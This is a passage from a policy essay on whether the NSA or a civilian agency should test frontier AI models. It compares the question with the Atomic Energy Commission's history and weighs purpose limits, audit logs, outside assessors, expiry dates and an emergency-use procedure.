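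According to Wills, presidents began applying the same reasoning to ordinary wars. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised Truman not to ask Congress for permission to fight in Korea, because asking would weaken the president's power to act at once. Officials could also dismiss critics who lacked access to secret information. When a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued for more time before a war over Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker replied that the admiral no longer had a security clearance.

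Critics think Wills attributes too much to the bomb. John Coffey (2011) calls the argument a fallacy because presidents had already gained power through the Civil War, two world wars and the Great Depression. George Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, doubts that secrecy and abuses of power would end if nuclear weapons disappeared, and thinks Pearl Harbor and rivalry with the Soviet Union would have been enough to centralise power. In the London Review of Books, Stephen Holmes argues that voters and Congress often pushed presidents into aggressive policies, and that the authority to launch nuclear weapons has been of little practical use to them.

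Wills is also wrong to say that Congress approved no money for the Manhattan Project. The chairmen of four committees approved its funds, which officials had hidden in other agencies' budgets. But most members did not know what they were voting for, so his point about secrecy still holds. Perkovich also agrees with Wills that Congress's sole power to authorise war is hard to reconcile with a president who might have five minutes to respond to a missile attack.

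The critics are more convincing about the causes, but a test of civilian control doesn't depend much on who is right. The Commission still held every nuclear core when Truman sent troops to Korea without asking Congress. If the bomb made the presidency stronger, civilian custody didn't prevent it, and if war and fear of communism did, custody was irrelevant.

### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

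In 1954 Congress let private companies build and run nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage the new industry and judge whether its reactors were safe. A security agency that wants the AI models it judges has a similar conflict, but the Commission was civilian and its conflict came from its mission.

In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe there. The Commission tried to keep the report confidential and approved construction anyway. Members of the Joint Committee were furious, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers' reports on reactors to be public. The reactor partly melted in 1966, though it did not harm the public.

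Critics complained more about the double role as new plants opened. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, while a separate agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977, took over research and weapons production. The Joint Committee also lost support because it too had promoted the industry. Congress abolished it in 1977 and, through *Public Law 95-110* (1977), transferred its right to be kept informed to ordinary committees.

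The split supports the critics' premise that an agency with a stake in a technology judges it badly, since Congress reached the same conclusion after 20 years of combining the two roles. Separation has drawbacks too, and the nuclear industry has long complained that the regulator makes reactors too slow and expensive to build. The split also did not make the regulator fully independent of the president. Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, a year before the Supreme Court made such dismissals easier to defend.

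### Why AI is different

The government made the first atomic bombs and owned the factories and the material, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred anyone else from making bombs. Private companies, however, make and own frontier AI models. To copy the Act, Congress would have to take the models from the companies, which would give the executive far more power than Trump's June 2026 order does.

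Custody is also a weaker control for software than for bombs. When the Commission gave the Air Force a bomb, the Commission had one fewer, and officials could count what each side held. An agency that gives another agency a model's weights still has its own copy, and the recipient can make more. Oversight would therefore require records of what people do with a model as well as who holds it.

The 1952 rule separating possession of warheads from their use could work because a warhead has very few uses, each important enough for a president to decide personally. Intelligence staff might use a model thousands of times a day to write code, translate messages or search files, and no president could approve each task. Because warheads are not surveillance tools, the history of atomic energy also provides almost no evidence about domestic surveillance, the danger that most worries many critics of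 an NSA lead.

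## Rules that could separate oversight from use

The coded locks Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe still worked after the armed forces took custody of the warheads. Rules on AI testing could similarly limit what officials do with a model, whichever agency tests it. Much of the danger that critics see in the NSA comes from the lack of such rules. The June order does not stop the NSA's testers from lending a model to colleagues who break into foreign networks, and it would not stop Commerce from lending one to the NSA. The choice of agency matters most when someone breaks a rule. An NSA analyst who misuses a model can run it on intercepted messages, which a Commerce tester does not have, so the NSA needs stricter rules to be equally safe.

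### The rules Trump rescinded

Until June 2026, the security agencies had some limits on their own use of AI, which President Joe Biden had set in October 2024 in a memorandum called NSM-25 and the White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework banned some uses, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

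One ban covered profiling or tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Because of the word "solely", an agency could avoid the ban by giving a second reason, such as suspected foreign influence, which was behind the Army's 1967 request to the NSA. Faiza Patel adds in Just Security that the framework never addressed how language models weaken the minimization rules.

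On 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance through NSPM-11, which instead bars the agencies from using AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts this ban among several signs that the administration had become more careful about AI. In the essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

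The ban adds little, because agencies already consider their purchases and searches of Americans' data lawful. The word "unauthorized" may help against an analyst who looks up a former partner, but not against a search the analyst's superiors approve. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although non-citizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

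The White House told the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for the government's most sensitive computers, to write the detailed rules by 3 September. Their policy was to include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The civilian rules require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its effects on people, so a policy that copied them would impose real requirements. No such policy appeared to be public in early December. Trump also ordered a classified annex by 3 September, which the public would not see.

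The agencies that use AI are well placed to shape these limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out how the committee works and describes the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for the systems it covers. More executive rules may follow from Jay Clayton's task force, which has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

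### Why limits on oneself are weak

Biden's framework lasted 19 months. Trump had formally left it in place when Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms. Anthropic insisted on limits in its contract at the time. If it had relied on the framework instead, it would have lost that protection in June.

A president doesn't have to publicly rescind a limit set by executive order. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed part of the Justice Department's secret opinions on the Bush-era wiretapping, which he had read. The department's lawyers had concluded that a president who departs from an executive order has not violated it, but has modified or waived it. Under that theory, agencies could follow different rules from the published ones.

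Some limits of this kind do last. Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and every president since has kept the ban, though government lawyers have interpreted it to allow killing terrorist leaders. The Army ended its domestic spying through its own directives. Both limits followed public scandals, which made them hard to drop. The AI framework followed no scandal, and few voters had heard of it.

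A rule is therefore worth more if someone outside the executive branch can enforce it.

| Rule | Premise it answers | Outsider who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation on tested models | Privileged access; access becomes power | The developer, by contract; courts, under a statute |
| Separate staff for testing and operations | Privileged access; buyers judge badly | Congressional committees |
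| Access logs open to auditors | Privileged access; use against citizens | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) |
| Unclassified reports | Secrecy weakens checks | Congress and the press |
| Published criteria and court review | Access becomes power; secrecy weakens checks | Courts |
| Expiry dates | Secrecy weakens checks | Congress, by refusing to renew |
| Ban on AI analysis of purchased data | Use against citizens | Courts, if Congress lets people sue |

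None of these rules directly settles whether oversight would be safer under a civilian agency, but each one that works makes the choice of agency matter less.

### Keeping a tested model for testing

Under a purpose limitation, an agency that received a model for testing could use it only for testing. The developer could write this limit into the agreement for sharing the model, since the June order already allows for conditions on "use". When the review ended, officials would delete their copy or lose their login. They would report any software flaws found during the review to the software's makers, not to the NSA's hackers.

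Current policy works against this separation. In NSPM-11, the White House told the agencies that AI technology they customise or build should be "made available across the national security enterprise to support multiple missions where possible". It also gave them 120 days to start exchanging models and data with each other. These instructions concern models already in use, but a test model would be hard to retrieve once it entered such an exchange.

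An agency could also buy the same model under an "any lawful use" contract, so the limit would matter mainly for access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which buyers don't ordinarily get.

The limits on sharing tax returns show how well a strict purpose limitation can work. Congress wrote them into law, with criminal penalties, yet the IRS still gave ICE addresses in 2025 until a judge stopped it. The judge could do so only because the limits were in a statute and people outside the government had learned of the sharing.

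Using separate staff for testing and hacking would make the limit easier to keep. Barring all contact between the two groups would waste the NSA's main advantage, its hackers' knowledge of what a dangerous tool looks like. A one-way rule would keep more of that advantage by letting hackers suggest which attacks to try, but not giving them the model or the results until the model is released.

The weakness is that one director commands both groups and can reassign or pressure their staff. Budget cuts can also undermine a tester. After Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, the department proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds in its 2027 budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee, meanwhile, wants the same office to check that autonomous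 weapons work in realistic conditions.

### What an auditor could find in the logs

The framework for reviewing models reportedly requires a log of all access, but the government keeps that log. To stop officials from editing it later, the system could attach to each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry would then change every later code. If the agency gave the latest code to an outsider each day, the outsider would learn nothing about the log's contents but would notice if anyone changed earlier entries.

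Reading the log is harder. Suppose testers send a model a million requests during a review and 1,000 of them are improper. An auditor who reads 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 20 are improper, the chance falls to about 6%, and the auditor would have to read about 139,000 for a 95% chance. Random checks can catch sloppy habits but are likely to miss a few searches about one senator, which is what political abuse would probably look like. Auditors would also need to search the log for the names of politicians and journalists, or have their own model read all of it.

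The auditor must also be hard to dismiss. Trump removed inspectors general and left the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without enough members to act, but only Congress can remove the head of the GAO, who serves a 15-year term. The Justice Department has long resisted the GAO's involvement in intelligence matters, so Congress would have to grant it access explicitly. Even with that access, the auditor could see only activity on the computers that keep logs. If someone copied the model's weights to another machine, the logs might show the copying but not how the copy was used.

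### Opening the judgment to outsiders

The NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered frontier model and, on the usual reading of the order, decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination because nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use.

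The Federation of American Scientists published the plan on 9 October, and it remains a proposal. It would help most against honest mistakes, such as a badly chosen time limit on a hacking task. It would do less about the conflict of interest, because these centres depend on government contracts, mostly from the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors one of the four centres the federation names, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor could instead have the Energy Department or Congress as its client.

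The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, since a utility that met them and was refused could point to a competitor that was accepted. The criteria could still fail to expose favouritism if they ended with a phrase such as "and other relevant factors".

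Criteria bind officials only if someone can ask a judge to apply them. Congress could require the government to give a developer written reasons by a deadline, and let the developer appeal to judges who can read classified evidence. The surveillance court already hears companies' challenges this way. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey a secret demand for customers' communications, and the court and its appeals panel heard the dispute before ruling against the company in 2008. Yahoo's lawyers couldn't see everything the government gave the judges.

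An appeal of this kind would probably correct clear errors but leave most judgments about danger unchanged, because judges defer to the government on national security. Developers may also be afraid to sue the officials who would judge their next model. If Congress allowed it, trade associations could bring cases for them.

Unclassified reports to Congress would be less burdensome. Each year the NSA could publish how many models it tested, how many it labelled as covered, how long each review took and how often anyone used a test model for another purpose. Similar yearly figures on Section 702 let Congress see the FBI's searches for Americans fall by more than 90% in three years. But such counts depend on definitions, and the Section 702 count would miss searches that a language model ran by meaning. There are also so few frontier developers that reporting one delayed model might identify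 the company, so the NSA would have to delay some figures by a year.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes officials ask for their powers again. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when the law behind it was about to expire and the government needed votes. On 5 June 2026, Senate Republicans who wanted changes to Section 702 joined in voting against a motion to take up its renewal, and the motion failed, as Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reported. Section 702 lapsed a week later.

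The lapse also shows that an expiry date may not end surveillance quickly. The deadline gave reformers leverage, but collection continued under the surveillance court's earlier approval.

It would be better for Congress to keep the duty to test models in permanent law and let only the agencies' access expire, with a deletion date for each copy of a model. If the whole testing system expired, nobody would have to check dangerous models, and developers could wait for that date. The June order sets no expiry date for the NSA's role. A president can end that role at any time, but Congress would have to pass a law to end it, probably over a veto.

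### The bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records, such as location data, they otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but it died without a Senate vote. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill first introduced in 2023, combined limits on such purchases with a warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans. The Brennan Center supports the bill, and Patel endorsed it in 2026, when it was still not law.

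A ban on buying data is easier to enforce than a ban on analysing it with AI, because purchases leave invoices. But a purchase ban alone would not stop agencies from running models on data they already hold. A ban on analysis would cover that data, but enforcing it would require a way to recognise Americans in the data, since a phone's movements don't reveal its owner's citizenship. Congress could tell agencies to treat any phone that spends most nights in the United States as an American's, unless a judge agrees that it is not.

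The best argument against both bans is that anyone else can still buy the data, including companies that work for foreign intelligence services. An American agency looking for Chinese spies would have less data to work with than the Chinese intelligence services that employ them. A warrant exception would address part of that concern, but it would not help when analysts don't yet know whom they are looking for.

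In Just Security, Patel argues that Congress should go further and require agencies to show that their limits on keeping data, revealing names and searching for information about Americans still work when staff use language models. Agencies would have to show this again each time the technology changes. An outsider would need to repeat the demonstration, since otherwise the agency would be the only judge of its own limits.

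Congress would most likely pass such rules through the annual defence bill. In his essay with Horowitz, Nguyen wants Congress to use the bill to write the main parts of NSPM-11 into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. That would make the ban permanent but no broader. The Senate Armed Services Committee's text, finished on 10 June, would require military AI systems to keep records of how they select targets and would create a database of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association, the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House had passed its own version by mid-October, but the Senate's had only cleared the committee.

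Three other proposals would replace the June system with a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three, which are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None had become law by 4 December.

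These proposals would put a civilian regulator in charge, as critics want, and give it more access than the NSA has now. Evaluators working inside a company could see models it never plans to release, which the June order's 30-day period doesn't cover. A purpose limitation would therefore matter more under the SAFE AI Act than it does today, because the regulator would have more information to pass on to a security agency that asked for it.

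### A capability that cannot wait

Suppose the NSA receives an unreleased AI model only to test it. During the review, testers give the model a copy of the software that a foreign military unit uses to control the computers it has hacked, and within an hour the model finds a way to take over the unit's control system. That same week, the unit is shutting down pumps at American water utilities, and the NSA has no other tool that works as fast.

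A rule without exceptions would require the security agencies to leave utilities to deal with an attack on their own. Few people would defend that, and a president would probably order the operation anyway, citing a constitutional duty to repel attacks. An exception for "national security" would be no better, because it would cover everything the NSA does.

The agency could first ask the developer for permission, which might take a few hours. Anthropic already had engineers helping the NSA use Mythos, so a company might well agree. But if the law required the company's consent, the company would have the veto over military operations that Hegseth complained about. The law could instead let the agency go ahead without consent for a few days.

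The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general approve surveillance of a target immediately in an emergency, but requires an application to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally can't use what it collected. A similar rule could let the attorney general approve, in writing, the use of a tested AI model for one operation against one target. The intelligence committees would be told within two days, and a panel of judges would decide within a week whether the emergency was real. An attack justifies skipping advance approval but not this later review, which doesn't delay the operation.

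Officials might not use the procedure. The surveillance law already had an emergency provision in October 2001, and Bush bypassed it. Still, because the law had offered a legal route, the Justice Department's lawyers had a stronger case when they refused to approve the programme in 2004.

The operation would also give the NSA a conflict of interest in reviewing the model. The foreign unit could use the same model to find and repair the hole in its own software, so the agency would have a strong reason to delay the release. Another official should take over the decision on that model, and the 30-day clock should keep running. Permission for the operation should end after a fixed time unless the judges extend it. Bush's secret authorisation of 2001 also had an end date, but he could renew it himself, and did so about every 45 days for more than five years.
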